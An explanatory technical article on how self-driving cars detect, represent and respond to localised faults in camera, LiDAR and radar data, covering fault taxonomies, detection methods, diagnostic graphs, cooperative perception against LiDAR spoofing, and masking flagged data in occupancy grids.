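# Using localised sensor-fault information to guide a self-driving car when part of its sensor data is untrusted

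## Sensors, local faults and what a driving system needs to know

A self-driving car steers and brakes based on what its cameras, radar and LiDAR measure. LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. Any of these sensors can go wrong in one small part of its view while the rest of its data stays sound. For example, a raindrop can settle on a lens, or a glass shop front can reflect laser light so that a cluster of points appears where there is no object. Some systems can detect such faults while driving and issue a fault flag, which is a message saying which sensor's data is suspect, where, since when and with what confidence. The flagged region is the point cluster, image area or volume of space to which the flag applies. The car then has to carry on, slow down or stop without reliable data for that region, and the right choice depends on what might be there.

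### From measurement to braking

A self-driving car's software turns sensor data into driving commands in a series of steps. Perception turns raw measurements into objects, lane markings and drivable space. Sensor fusion, which is part of perception, combines data from several sensors into one description of the surroundings. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) gives a simple example in which one detector lists the obstacles in the camera image, another lists those in the LiDAR data, and a fusion module merges the two lists. A tracker then links detections over time, so that a shape detected ten times a second is treated as one cyclist with a position and a velocity. Prediction estimates where the cyclist will go, planning chooses a path and a speed for the car, and control converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands. Localisation runs alongside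 these steps and works out where the car is.

An error at the start of the processing chain can look like reliable information by the end. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin, 2026) gives an example in which a forward camera and a LiDAR drift out of alignment by one degree, which shifts one against the other by 1.75 m at a range of 100 m. Fusion then matches a pedestrian in the image to the wrong laser points. The tracker receives a measurement that looks consistent and reports a position with a small margin of error. The forecast based on that position is too narrow, and the planner accepts a gap in traffic that it should have rejected. No module broke down, but information about the uncertainty in the sensor data never reached the planner, which needed it.

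### What each sensor measures and misses

A camera measures the light that falls on each pixel. It captures colour, texture and lettering, which makes it good for recognising objects. A single camera does not measure distance, so software has to infer it from cues such as apparent size and perspective. Iqbal and colleagues point out that software can assign high confidence to a wrong estimate. Glare, darkness and fog degrade the image.

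LiDAR times the round trip of a laser pulse. The range is R = cτ/2, where c is the speed of light and τ is the round-trip time, so an echo from 30 m away arrives after about 200 billionths of a second. The measurement is precise, but it requires enough light to return. Dark material may absorb too much of the pulse, and rain and fog weaken it in both directions. According to Iqbal and colleagues, the chance of detecting a distant object falls well below 50% in heavy rain and dense fog. Droplets, ice and mud on the sensor's window also produce false returns close to the car.

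Radar sends out radio waves and measures an object's range and how fast it is approaching or receding. Darkness and fog have little effect on it. It is less precise about direction. A good current unit resolves about one degree horizontally, or half a metre at 30 m, so it can fail to separate a pedestrian from a parked van beside them. Radar echoes also bounce off buildings and barriers and arrive late, so they seem to come from an object further away.

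Designers therefore mount several sensors of each type with overlapping views. Waymo (2024), the American robotaxi company, described a sixth-generation system with 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars that cover all sides of the vehicle out to 500 m. Waymo (2026) announced the start of fully autonomous operation with this system. If one sensor loses part of its view, another may still cover that area.

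### Local faults

Safety engineers distinguish a fault from its consequences. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) takes its definitions from ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic safety. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a part fail, an error is a discrepancy between a measured value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of an intended behaviour. If mud covers a LiDAR window, the mud is a fault, the missing points are an error, and not braking for a pedestrian behind the mud is a failure. The paper also uses "fault" for outside conditions such as fog, which the standard's definition strictly excludes. This broader usage suits a planner, which has to handle missing data whatever the cause.

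Global faults, such as a dead cable, a saturated image or the one-degree misalignment above, affect a whole sensor, while local faults affect only part of its data. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) simulate damage to camera and LiDAR data and record it in a mask, a grid that gives every pixel a value between 0 (untouched) and 1 (destroyed). A global fault has the same value at every pixel, while a local fault is confined to one area, such as a small patch of the image covered by a water drop or a wedge of the LiDAR's sweep emptied by a blockage. A system that can only switch whole sensors on and off must either let the damaged area into the fused picture or throw away the lane markings, obstacles and traffic lights that the same sensor still shows correctly.

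Local faults can hide real things or make false ones appear. The entries below come from the catalogue by Possenti and colleagues and are sorted here by effect.

| Cause | What happens to the data | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mud, dirt or insects on a lens or window | Blind spot or weak signal in one direction | Hides |
| Water on asphalt | No laser return from the road surface | Hides |
| Dark or absorptive material | Too little laser light comes back | Hides |
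| A faulty filter inside the sensor | The sensor discards valid detections | Hides |
| Radar echoes off roadside structures | Late echoes from places with no object | Invents |
| Another vehicle's LiDAR or radar | Patterned noise | Invents |
| Dust, smoke or debris in the air | Spurious points and lost contrast | Both |

How long a fault lasts also matters, and ISO 26262 distinguishes permanent, intermittent and transient faults. Low sun stops dazzling a camera when the car turns a corner, but a cracked lens stays cracked until someone replaces it. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between active faults, which come from damage to the sensor, and passive faults, which come from the surroundings. The two classifications do not match exactly, because passive faults can be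 brief or lasting. Mud can persist for the rest of the trip and covers the same pixels wherever the car goes, while a reflection in a shop window is tied to a place on the street, so the car leaves it behind.

The same symptom can have several causes. *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation* (Viktor, 2026), a review of 65 studies, lists five explanations for sparse LiDAR returns: dark material, long distance, rain or snow, a partly blocked opening and failing hardware. Only the last two are problems with the sensor itself. Deliberate interference can also produce false or missing data, and sometimes resembles a natural fault. Antonante and colleagues therefore treat fault detection (something is wrong) and fault identification (which part is wrong) as separate problems. A flag must cover both to guide driving.

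A car cannot switch to a fallback if it fails to detect that its sensing has degraded. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, has been investigating whether Tesla's FSD driving system fails in this way in poor visibility. Its summary covers an estimated 2.4 million vehicles and nine incidents, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, shows that the inquiry is continuing at a higher level and still describes the failure as potential.

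### Free, occupied and unknown space

Many driving systems keep an occupancy grid, a map of the surroundings divided into small cells. *OA-MPPI* (2026), a paper on drone flight, describes a common way to fill one from laser data. When a pulse returns, the system treats the cell where it ended as more likely to be occupied and the cells it crossed as more likely to be free. A cell that no pulse has resolved stays unknown. For road vehicles, *Inverse RL Scene Dynamics Learning for Nonlinear Predictive Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) builds a grid with the same three labels from LiDAR and radar together.

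For a car with a fault flag, unknown space is space that the car has no trusted evidence to call either free or occupied. The word "trusted" does the work. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) defines hidden space as everything on the map that is neither occupied by a known object nor visible to the car. If O is the occupied part and V the visible part, the hidden part H is

H = (not O) ∩ (not V).

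A fault flag effectively moves the flagged region from V to H, unless another sensor covers it. The sensor still points at the region, but the system can no longer rely on its data there.

A driving system should not delete suspect points and treat the gap as empty road, because an empty patch in a point cloud may mean a black car, wet asphalt or mud on the window as well as empty air. A pulse that crossed a cell and came back from something beyond it is much better evidence that the cell is free, but it is unreliable when the return is false. A pulse that bounced off glass seems to have travelled through it, so the grid will mark the cells behind the glass as free although no light went there. Deleting the false point does not by itself undo that marking. *Action-Aware Pro-Active Safe Exploration for Mobile Robot Mapping* (2025) states the property worth protecting, that the free space on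 the map must always lie inside the space that is really free. A map with this property may still leave out some clear road.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes a Waymo car that hit a passenger car hidden by a city bus in San Francisco in October 2023, and another that struck a cyclist hidden by a delivery truck in February 2024. The reports assign no blame. A blocked sensor leaves a planner with much the same problem as a vehicle blocking the view. The paper also cites 11 occasions in Apple's 2023 report to the Californian authorities on which a safety driver had to take over because something obstructed the sensors' view. A truck is easier to deal with in one respect, because the area it hides shifts as the car creeps forward, whereas dirt on a lens moves with the car.

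### Two opposite errors

The first error is reacting to a ghost object, which is an object that the system reports but that does not exist. Ghosts can occur without an attacker. In *Ghost-FWL*, Ikeda, Hara and colleagues (2026) recorded them around glass façades, shop fronts and indoor glass walls. Removing the ghost points from the data reduced the false detections they caused in a 3D object detector about fiftyfold. A detector's own confidence score does not reliably distinguish ghosts from real objects. In recordings made for *MirrorGuard* (2026), which studies mirrors placed in view of a LiDAR, the detector's highest score for a phantom car was 0.705, while its median score for the real objects it found was 0.70.

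The usual harm from a phantom obstacle is unnecessary hard braking. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), a phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. The car behind may not stop in time, and in 38.7% of the affected runs the time gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 s immediately after the false braking.

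False exclusion, the opposite error, means discarding data that came from a real object. A filter strict enough to remove every phantom will eventually remove a person. *MirrorGuard* reports results for both kinds of error. With its filter switched on, the detector no longer labelled the phantom a car in any of 216 scans, and it still found 3,275 of the 3,296 real objects it had found before. Losing 21 objects, about 0.6%, is a good result for a filter. However, the count does not show where those objects stood, and missing one in the car's lane would matter far more than missing twenty on the pavement.

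### How long the car can wait

The weight of a flagged region depends on what the car is doing. Viktor's example is a blocked rear camera, which has little relevance on a straight stretch of motorway and becomes critical during a lane change. For a region straight ahead, the figure to compare it with is the stopping distance,

d = v·t + v²/(2a).

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time (from the decision to brake until the brakes take hold) and a the deceleration. The first term is the distance the car covers before it starts to slow. The second is the braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed.

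The running example is a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when a fault flag arrives for a cluster of LiDAR points 30 m ahead in its lane. The car covers 6.9 m during its 0.5 s reaction time and another 19.3 m while braking at 5 m/s², so it needs 26.2 m to stop. That leaves 3.8 m, which the car crosses in 0.27 s. A LiDAR running at 10 Hz completes a sweep every 0.1 s, so the car can wait for two more sweeps before it must brake.

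This leaves little time to wait. If the car waits for five sweeps and the cluster is a stationary vehicle, it hits that vehicle at about 20 km/h. If the fault has stretched the measured range by 20%, the object is really 25 m away and it is already too late to brake in time. Waiting is still useful, because 72.6% of the phantoms that caused emergency braking in the highway runs above lasted less than 0.3 s. A pause only slightly longer than this car has time for would have outlasted most of them.

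The system has three fallbacks short of ending the trip and seeking a minimal risk condition (the stable, stopped state for a car that cannot or should not continue). It can mask the flagged cluster, which removes the data before anything uses it, or discount it, which keeps the data but gives it less weight. It can fill the region with a prediction of where things are now, based on earlier trusted data. Or it can rely on the remaining sensors and check whether camera and radar show anything at 30 m, which helps only if the same rain or dirt has not degraded them too.

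## Producing a fault flag and judging how far to trust it

In the running example, the LiDAR outputs the cluster at 30 m in the same form as every other cluster, so other software has to detect that something is wrong with it. That software can compare the cluster with another sensor's view, earlier frames, known examples of dirty or blocked sensors, or a nearby vehicle's scan. These comparisons differ in how precisely they locate a fault and in which faults they miss.

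### Comparing two sensors over the same area

In *Cross-modal Matching CNN for Autonomous Driving Sensor Data Monitoring*, Chen, Liu and Pei trained a neural network to check a camera image against a LiDAR scan. The laser points are first projected onto the image, which gives a sparse picture with a distance wherever a point landed. One branch of the network computes a numerical description of each small area of the camera image, and another does the same for the laser picture. The network then produces a map of the difference between the two descriptions at each position, where a large difference means that the image and scan do not match. Some fusion networks learn a similar map to weight the data, but here it is used to raise an alarm.

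Real faults are too rare to supply enough training examples, so the researchers made their own from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. For instance, they paired scans with images taken a few frames earlier or later, or shifted the assumed position of a sensor by up to half a metre. On a test set in which half the examples were faulty, the network scored 98.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed faults and false alarms. The test faults were all synthetic, but some, including blur and stray laser points, were absent from the training data. In one example, the researchers blacked out part of an image to imitate a blocked lens, and the same part of the map showed a strong mismatch. They did not measure how accurately the map outlines a fault.

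The map covers only positions where a laser point landed. If mud on the LiDAR window removes every point from a sector, or a black car absorbs the pulses, the method has no points to compare with the image and does not flag the gap. It also misses faults that distort both sensors in matching ways, though Chen and colleagues assume such faults are very unlikely.

A simpler approach compares lists of detected objects. Antonante and colleagues count the obstacles that each sensor reports in the area both can see, and the test fails if the counts differ. Further tests pair the nearest obstacles and check that their positions agree to within 2.5 m and that their classes match. These tests can trace a fault to a single object, but they can mislabel the fault. For example, if the LiDAR reports a ghost object and misses a real car nearby, the counts still agree. The ghost is then paired with the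 car that the camera detected, and the fault looks like a misplaced object.

Neither approach shows which sensor is wrong. Suppose the LiDAR reports a cluster at 30 m and the camera shows clear road. The LiDAR may have produced a ghost, or the camera may have missed a dark car, and the test fails in the same way in both cases. Let p_L and p_C be the probabilities, before the comparison, that the LiDAR and the camera are wrong about this spot. If their errors are independent and the test fails whenever exactly one of them is wrong, the odds after a failed test are

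P(LiDAR wrong) / P(camera wrong) = p_L(1 − p_C) / [p_C(1 − p_L)].

The disagreement shows that there is a fault, but it doesn't change the relative odds of which sensor has it, because everything on the right-hand side was known before the test. If both sensors are equally reliable, the odds are even. Changing them requires other information, such as a radar reading or the knowledge that low sun is shining into the camera.

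### Comparing a cluster with earlier frames

Real objects do not normally appear from nowhere. Cho and colleagues, in *Towards Attack-Resilient and Robust Perception Systems*, use this fact to find fake objects that an attacker has injected into a LiDAR scan. The software predicts from earlier frames where points should be now, merges these predicted points with the new scan and groups all the points by closeness. It sets aside the groups that contain predicted points and treats the rest as suspect, because they match nothing in the earlier frames.

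The result depends on two settings: the largest gap allowed between neighbouring points and the smallest number of points that counts as a group. With the best settings for densely packed fake points, the method caught 95.2% of fake pedestrians with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. Sparse fake points needed a gap three times as large, and detection fell to 85.4% while the false-alarm rate rose to 9.3%. The type of fake points a car will face is not known in advance. The false-alarm rates appear to be per frame. If so, a LiDAR running at 10 Hz would raise a false alarm about every two seconds with the settings for dense points and about every second with those for sparse points.

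Most of the method's failures occur when fake points lie close to a real object, because the grouping step joins them to it. Cho and colleagues consider this fairly harmless, since the car has to avoid the real object anyway. This argument is weaker if the real object is a parked car and the fake points extend from it into the lane.

Any method that compares current sensor data with earlier data can also flag new objects by mistake and miss faults that persist. The software may flag a real pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, because the pedestrian doesn't appear in the earlier data. It may also accept a reflection as a real object if the reflection has been in view for a second.

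### Recognising a dirty or blocked sensor

Dirt on a lens has a recognisable appearance, so a network can learn to find it in a single image. *TiledSoilingNet*, which Chen and colleagues cite, divides the images from a car's surround-view cameras into tiles and estimates how much of each tile is dirty. The tile size sets the resolution. For example, if a camera has a 50° field of view and 20 tiles across the image, each tile is 2.5° wide and covers 1.3 m at a range of 30 m. A tile gives a direction but no distance, so the flagged region is a wedge extending outwards from the camera.

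Another method in their survey looks for parts of the picture that stay the same while the car moves, as a splash of mud does. It needs no examples of dirt, but it cannot work while the car is stopped at a light.

In *Hybrid 3D Graph Convolutional Network and Transformer for Lidar Fault Detection*, Seong, Kim and colleagues sort LiDAR scans into four classes: normal, failed laser channels, points missing all around, and points missing from particular sectors. They made the faulty scans by deleting points from 7,000 normal ones. Their network reached 96.25% accuracy overall, but on a separate test set it recognised only 81.1% of the scans with missing sectors, which are the local faults that matter most here. It gives one label for the whole scan, so a further step would have to find the affected sector. It also discards points more than 3 m from the sensor, forwards or sideways, so it may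 detect dirt on the sensor window but cannot assess a cluster of points 30 m down the road.

### Combining many tests in a diagnostic graph

One failed comparison doesn't identify which sensor is faulty, so Antonante and colleagues combine many comparisons in a diagnostic graph. The graph has a node for each way a module or its output can fail, such as the camera's obstacle list omitting an object or including one that isn't there. Each test links the failures it can reveal. For example, the test that compares the LiDAR and camera obstacle lists links errors in one list to errors in the other. Other links record prior knowledge, for instance that a module must be faulty if its output is wrong.

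The software then looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the failed tests. Let f_i be 1 if failure i is present and 0 if it is not. The task is to

minimise Σ f_i, so that every failed test involves at least one failure with f_i = 1.

Suppose the camera disagrees with both the LiDAR and the radar, while the LiDAR and the radar agree with each other. A camera fault alone would explain both disagreements. Otherwise, the LiDAR and the radar would both have to be faulty, so the software selects the camera as the simpler explanation. If all three sensors disagree with one another, at least two must be wrong, and the method provides no basis for choosing among the three possible pairs.

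Choosing the smallest set assumes that one fault is more likely than two. A common-cause failure, in which one cause degrades several sensors at once, breaks that assumption. If heavy rain hides a pedestrian from both the LiDAR and the camera, both show a clear road. Only the radar detects the pedestrian, so the software marks the one correct sensor as faulty.

The paper also calculates how many simultaneous faults a set of tests can tell apart. A graph is κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify every fault correctly, provided that no more than κ faults are present. For tests that each compare two items, and that may pass if both are wrong in the same way, one condition is

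κ ≤ (N − 1)/2,

where N is the number of possible failures. Two sensors with one possible failure each give κ = 0, which is the ambiguity described above. Three sensors, each compared with the other two, give κ = 1. Larger graphs must also meet conditions on how many tests involve each failure and how widely the tests connect them.

The quality of the tests matters as much as their number. For the graph the researchers built for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, the limit is five faults if every test fails whenever something it checks is wrong. It drops to three if a test may pass when everything it checks is wrong. The easiest tests to build may pass whenever any fault is present. With those the limit is zero, so there is no guarantee, although the diagnosis may still often be right.

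A probabilistic version of the method allows for unreliable tests. It estimates from data how often each test catches a fault and how often it raises a false alarm, then searches for the most probable set of faults. Unlike the smallest-set method, it can treat a failed test as a false alarm.

### The Apollo experiment

Antonante and colleagues tried these methods on Apollo in a driving simulator. The virtual car detected obstacles with a LiDAR, a forward camera and a radar. Eighteen tests compared the three obstacle lists and the fused list with one another every 0.3 s. The ten scenarios varied in time of day and weather, and included an overturned truck, a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck and two turkeys walking into the road. The simulator supplied the true positions of all objects, so the researchers could check each diagnosis. The table gives the share of possible failures that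 each method correctly labelled as present or absent.

| Method | All | Outputs | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable set of faults | 93.30% | 96.72% | 83.03% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.06% | 93.69% | 83.18% |
| Mark the less reliable source in each failed test | 92.39% | 94.65% | 85.61% |
| Mark everything in each failed test | 84.85% | 89.09% | 72.12% |

The probabilistic method did best overall, but was only about one percentage point ahead of a fixed ranking of the sources by reliability. High accuracy is also easier to reach when most failures are usually absent. The probabilistic method found only 67.12% of the faults present, and 85.22% of the faults it reported were real.

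The probabilistic method was worse than the basic rules at determining whether anything was wrong at all. Declaring a fault whenever any test failed was right in 89.09% of cases, compared with 76.67% for the probabilistic method. A designer could therefore treat any failed test as a reason for caution and use the graph to work out which data to distrust.

In another scenario, the camera failed to detect a deer crossing the road, but the radar detected it, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 s before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 m/s and needed 1.4 s to stop. In ten repetitions under varied conditions, the average warning was 7.54 s, with no false alarms. However, the alarm disappeared for a short stretch of the approach because the deer had left the radar's field of view and the camera and LiDAR both missed it, so no two sensors disagreed. A monitor of this type can therefore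 fail to raise an alarm in the most dangerous case, when every sensor misses the obstacle.

The graph shows which output is faulty, such as the camera's obstacle list, but not where in the scene the fault is. To produce a local flag, the software has to go back to the failed comparison and take the position of the unmatched obstacle.

### Diagnosis since 2025

In *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) find faulty modules by replacing a suspect module's output with the correct output and rerunning the scenario. If the failure disappears, that module was part of the cause. Their software searches in stages, so it can also find several faults that contribute to the same failure. On real faults that developers had reported in Autoware, another open-source driving system, it scored 95.39% on a measure that penalises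 both missed and wrongly named modules.

In a road test, the car failed to detect a pedestrian standing close to a parked car about 13 m ahead. The software traced this to the module that groups laser points, and the pedestrian was detected once the software corrected that module's output. The method requires correct information about what was on the road, and it took 4.67 minutes on average for the real faults. It cannot produce a flag while the car is driving, but engineers can use it to find which modules need their own test.

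Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, avoid the need for a second sensor. They predict what a set of simple measurements, such as image sharpness and the number of pixels that do not change, would look like under each possible fault. A broken lens, for example, increases the number of unchanging pixels. After each new measurement r, the software updates the weight w_i of each fault i:

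new w_i = w_i · p(r | fault i) / Σ_j w_j · p(r | fault j).

The software can also choose a movement that makes the possible faults easier to tell apart. In a simulation of a spacecraft photographing an asteroid, every method tested identified severe faults within 0.4 s, but only the one that chose its own movements identified the mild faults. A car in traffic has much less freedom to move just to diagnose a fault. The method also assumes that only one fault is present at a time.

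### Comparing scans with nearby vehicles

A nearby vehicle views the same road from another position and through a different LiDAR. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this second view to recognise three attacks. In the first, an attacker fires laser pulses at a car's LiDAR to create a ghost object. The second uses the same technique to hide a real object, because the sensor registers false points in front of the object and discards the true echo, which arrives later. In the third, someone puts an object on the road whose shape the detection software fails to recognise.

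The car requests point clouds from its neighbours and converts every scan, including its own, into occupied areas. It first removes points that belong to the ground or to structures on its map. It then draws an outline around each remaining cluster and its shadow, the ground that the cluster hides from the LiDAR. Finally, it widens the outline to allow for measurement noise and the gaps between laser points. The resulting occupied area therefore contains everything that might be in or behind the cluster.

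A decision tree sorts the car's own points by checking them against the neighbour's occupied areas:

1. The software takes each cluster that the car's detector has recognised as an object. If all its points lie inside the neighbour's occupied areas, the object is real. If any point lies outside them, the object is a ghost.
2. It then removes these clusters. If no points remain, there is nothing else to explain.
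3. If points do remain, there is an object that the detector has not recognised. If some of the points lie outside the neighbour's occupied areas, an attacker has injected false points to hide something. If they all lie inside, the cause is either injected points that the neighbour cannot see or a specially shaped object. The tree does not separate these two cases.

The unsafe region is the overlap between what the two vehicles consider occupied. If A_1, A_2 and so on are the car's own occupied areas and B_1, B_2 and so on are the neighbour's, then

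unsafe region = (A_1 ∪ A_2 ∪ …) ∩ (B_1 ∪ B_2 ∪ …).

The region excludes a ghost obstacle in one scan if the neighbour's scan shows open road there. It includes a pedestrian hidden by false points, because the pedestrian is in the shadow those points cast in the car's own scan and is directly visible in the neighbour's. Zhang and colleagues prove that the region contains every real obstacle in the area both scans cover.

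The method was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, with two vehicles 20 m apart. It correctly classified a scene without an attack, a ghost 8 m ahead of the car, and two attempts to hide a pedestrian 12 m ahead. The tests did not include the specially shaped object. They covered only one arrangement per case, so they show that the logic works but do not give an error rate.

The controller treats the unsafe region as a place the car must not enter. It repeatedly plans a short series of speed and steering commands, carries out the first and plans again from the new position. Among the permitted plans it prefers those that keep the car near the middle of its lane with little control effort. Let h be a measure of the distance to the unsafe region, positive outside it and zero at the edge. Each step must satisfy

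h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now),

where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, a car 5 m from the region may come no closer than 4 m in the next step and 3.2 m in the one after. It can approach the edge more and more slowly but cannot cross it. In the run that the paper describes, the simulated car reached a goal about 9.5 m away without entering the region.

The method assumes at most one attack at a time. Zhang and colleagues justify this by noting that current spoofing equipment can target only one LiDAR, and that fooling several vehicles consistently would take a lot of coordination. If attackers did place matching ghosts in both scans, the tree would classify the ghost as real.

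Natural faults are a more serious problem for a general-purpose flag. All three attacks leave points in the scan, whereas mud and dark surfaces remove them. If the neighbour's LiDAR gets no return from a black car and the software treats the gap as open road, the overlap no longer includes the car. The proof applies only where both scans have coverage, so it does not cover this case. Software that uses the method must check that the neighbour's pulses reached the ground at that spot.

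Alignment matters too, because one point outside the neighbour's area is enough to label an object a ghost. The margin covers noise and point spacing, but not communication delays. If a neighbour travelling at 50 km/h sends a position that is 0.1 s old, its scan is 1.4 m out of place. A large car's positions in the two scans would still partly overlap, and the car would stay in the unsafe region, but a pedestrian might not.

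### What a flag should contain

A planner can use a fault flag only if the flag specifies which sensor data is untrusted and for how long. The values below are illustrative and apply to the running example.

| Field | Example | Why the planner needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Front LiDAR | Camera and radar data for the same place remain usable |
| Region and margin | Cluster 30 m ahead, 1.8 m wide, plus 0.5 m on each side | The fault may extend beyond the points that revealed it |
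| Fault type | Possible ghost | A ghost and a hidden object call for different responses |
| Confidence | 49% that the cluster is spurious | Weak evidence should not justify deleting data |
| Start time | 0.2 s ago | Predictions must start from data older than the fault |
| Expiry | 0.3 s from now unless renewed | An old flag should not block a clear road |

The flag should also indicate whether the flagged region moves with the car, as with mud on a window, or stays at one place on the street, as with a reflection.

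The start time should be the time of the first suspect measurement, which may be earlier than the flag. Seong and colleagues report a fault only after their network has exceeded a confidence threshold several times in a row. If a system requires three detections at 10 Hz, the first suspect scan is already 0.2 s old when the flag appears. In the running example, the car has 0.27 s before it must brake, so this rule uses most of that time.

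A single confidence value can also hide the difference between evidence against an object and a lack of evidence. Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch (2020), in *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems*, keep the two apart in a system for roadside sensors. They divide belief between "exists", "does not exist" and "unknown". Let A express how well the sensor can judge that spot, given its general reliability, its field of view and anything in the way. Let B express how plausible the reported object is. Then

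exists = A·B, does not exist = A·(1 − B), unknown = 1 − A.

If A = 1 and B = 0.5, the sensor has a good view and the evidence is evenly divided. If A = 0.4 and B = 0.5, belief is again equal for and against (0.2 each), but the remaining 0.6 is unknown. A better view could settle the matter in the second case, so slowing down to get one makes more sense there than in the first.

### How often a flag is wrong

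Even an accurate detector produces many wrong flags if real faults are rare. As an illustration, suppose that 1% of LiDAR clusters are spurious, and that a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones. Out of 10,000 clusters, 100 are spurious and 9,900 are real. The detector flags 95 of the spurious clusters and 99 of the real ones. The probability that a flagged cluster is spurious is therefore

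95 / (95 + 99) = 49%.

About half of the flagged clusters are real objects, so a car that deleted every flagged cluster would remove 99 real objects along with 95 ghosts. The danger of each wrong deletion would depend on where the object was and how fast the car was going.

The share of flags that are correct depends on the surroundings. If 10% of clusters are spurious, as might happen in a street full of glass shop fronts, about 91% of the same detector's flags are correct. That share falls to about 9% if only 0.1% of clusters are spurious. Confidence in a flag should therefore depend on the location and weather as well as the detector's test results.

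A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. Suppose it has the same error rates and the system flags only clusters that fail both checks. Of the 10,000 clusters, the system would then flag about 90 spurious ones and one real one, so about 99% of its flags would be right. Running the same detector again on the next scan helps less. If it flagged a real car because the car's dark paint returned too few points, it would probably make the same mistake a tenth of a second later.

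## Removing or down-weighting the flagged data

When a fault flag arrives for the cluster at 30 m, the suspect points are still in the LiDAR scan. The software can mask them, discount them, or repair them by correcting their values or filling in new ones, and each option gives the next stage of processing different data.

| Operation | What happens to the flagged points | What the next stage receives |
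|---|---|---|
| Masking | Software deletes them | A scan with a gap |
| Repair | Software corrects or replaces them | A scan that looks complete but is partly estimated |
| Discounting | Software keeps them and lowers their weight | All the points, with a weight for each |

Removing, repairing and down-weighting flagged data can all cause errors in later processing. A gap left by removed data looks like empty road, a repaired scan looks like a measured one, and weights have no effect on a detector that has no input for them.

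### Masking without creating free road

If masking deletes the cluster, the scan contains nothing at 30 m, just as it would if the road were clear. A planner that treated the road as clear would drive on at full speed, and at the example flag's 49% confidence, a real object would be in the way about half the time.

Even when the sensor works perfectly, a scan stored as a list of points does not distinguish free space from space that no beam reached. Hu, Ziglar and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *What You See is What You Get* that such a list discards the path each pulse took, and with it the evidence of free space. They recover this evidence by ray casting, which fills an occupancy grid from the pulses' paths as described earlier. *Occ3D* (2023), a benchmark for software that predicts which cells around a car are occupied, also uses ray casting to label its data. Labelling every cell without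 points as free would mislabel occupied cells that no beam had reached.

The software should leave out the flagged pulses before ray casting, because deleting a false point afterwards does not undo the free cells marked along its path. Cells that only those pulses crossed then stay unknown. In the running example, the flagged region is 2.8 m wide at 30 m, including a 0.5 m margin on each side. The wedge it fills from the LiDAR's position is 5.6 m wide at 60 m. Both the cluster and the space behind it need to be labelled unknown, whether the cluster is a real van or a reflection in glass.

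The road in front of the cluster is easier to keep marked as clear. The lower laser beams hit the asphalt at shorter distances, and those unflagged returns still show a clear surface up to the last point they reach. This no longer holds if the fault affects measured distances. If the LiDAR has stretched the range by 20%, an object measured at 30 m is actually at 25 m, so the last 5 m in front of the cluster should be marked unknown too.

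The car should not mark grid cells as free just because a LiDAR pulse sent through them did not return. According to *On Onboard LiDAR-based Flying Object Detection* (2023), a paper on drones, many LiDARs do not distinguish a pulse that hit nothing from one that hit something closer than the sensor's minimum range. Mud on a car's sensor window could therefore produce the same output as open sky.

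A grid also combines many scans. If the fault began 0.2 s before the flag arrived, about two suspect scans are already in the grid, and masking the newest one does not remove them. The software can store the last few scans separately and rebuild the affected cells without the flagged data.

The planner still needs a policy for unknown cells. *FOSCo-Net* (2026), a paper on robots in forests, describes the usual choice between treating unknown space as free, which risks hitting something hidden, and treating it as occupied, which can block every route between the trees. *SparseAlign* (2025) gives a simple rule for cars: they can drive through space known to be empty but must avoid areas without measurements. A car in a city cannot keep away from all unmeasured space, because there is always some behind parked vehicles, but it can avoid entering unknown space in its own lane too fast to stop.

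### Gaps that a neural network has never seen

Unlike an occupancy grid, a camera image has no label for unknown, so software that masks a muddy patch has to fill it with some colour, usually black. The network that processes the image may then treat the black patch as part of the scene.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured this effect on photographs of everyday objects. They blacked out small squares and recorded the predictions of a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier. The predictions shifted towards a few unrelated categories, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because of the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to the photograph. They changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant squares first.

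A convolutional network slides small filters over a complete grid of pixels, so it cannot skip a missing region. A vision transformer processes an image as separate patches, so the software can leave some out. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer usually kept its original answer or gave a related one. Retraining the convolutional network on images with half the patches removed at random also made it much more stable. These experiments show that a system should not blank out part of an image unless its network has seen similar gaps in training. However, the task was to name the main subject of a photograph, so the results do not show how often missing patches would cause mistakes in a driving system.

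Training on data with gaps also helps with LiDAR. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of LiDAR Odometry and Localization*, Yang, Pham and Yang (2024) retrained a neural network that estimates a car's movement by comparing successive scans. The training scans had ten kinds of simulated damage, including holes, missing layers and thinned-out areas. The network's errors on damaged scans fell by up to 35.79% and came close to those on clean scans. On undamaged scans, the error fell by 2.7% on one recording and rose by 3.3% on another. The test used the same kinds of damage as the training, so it does not show how the network would handle a new kind.

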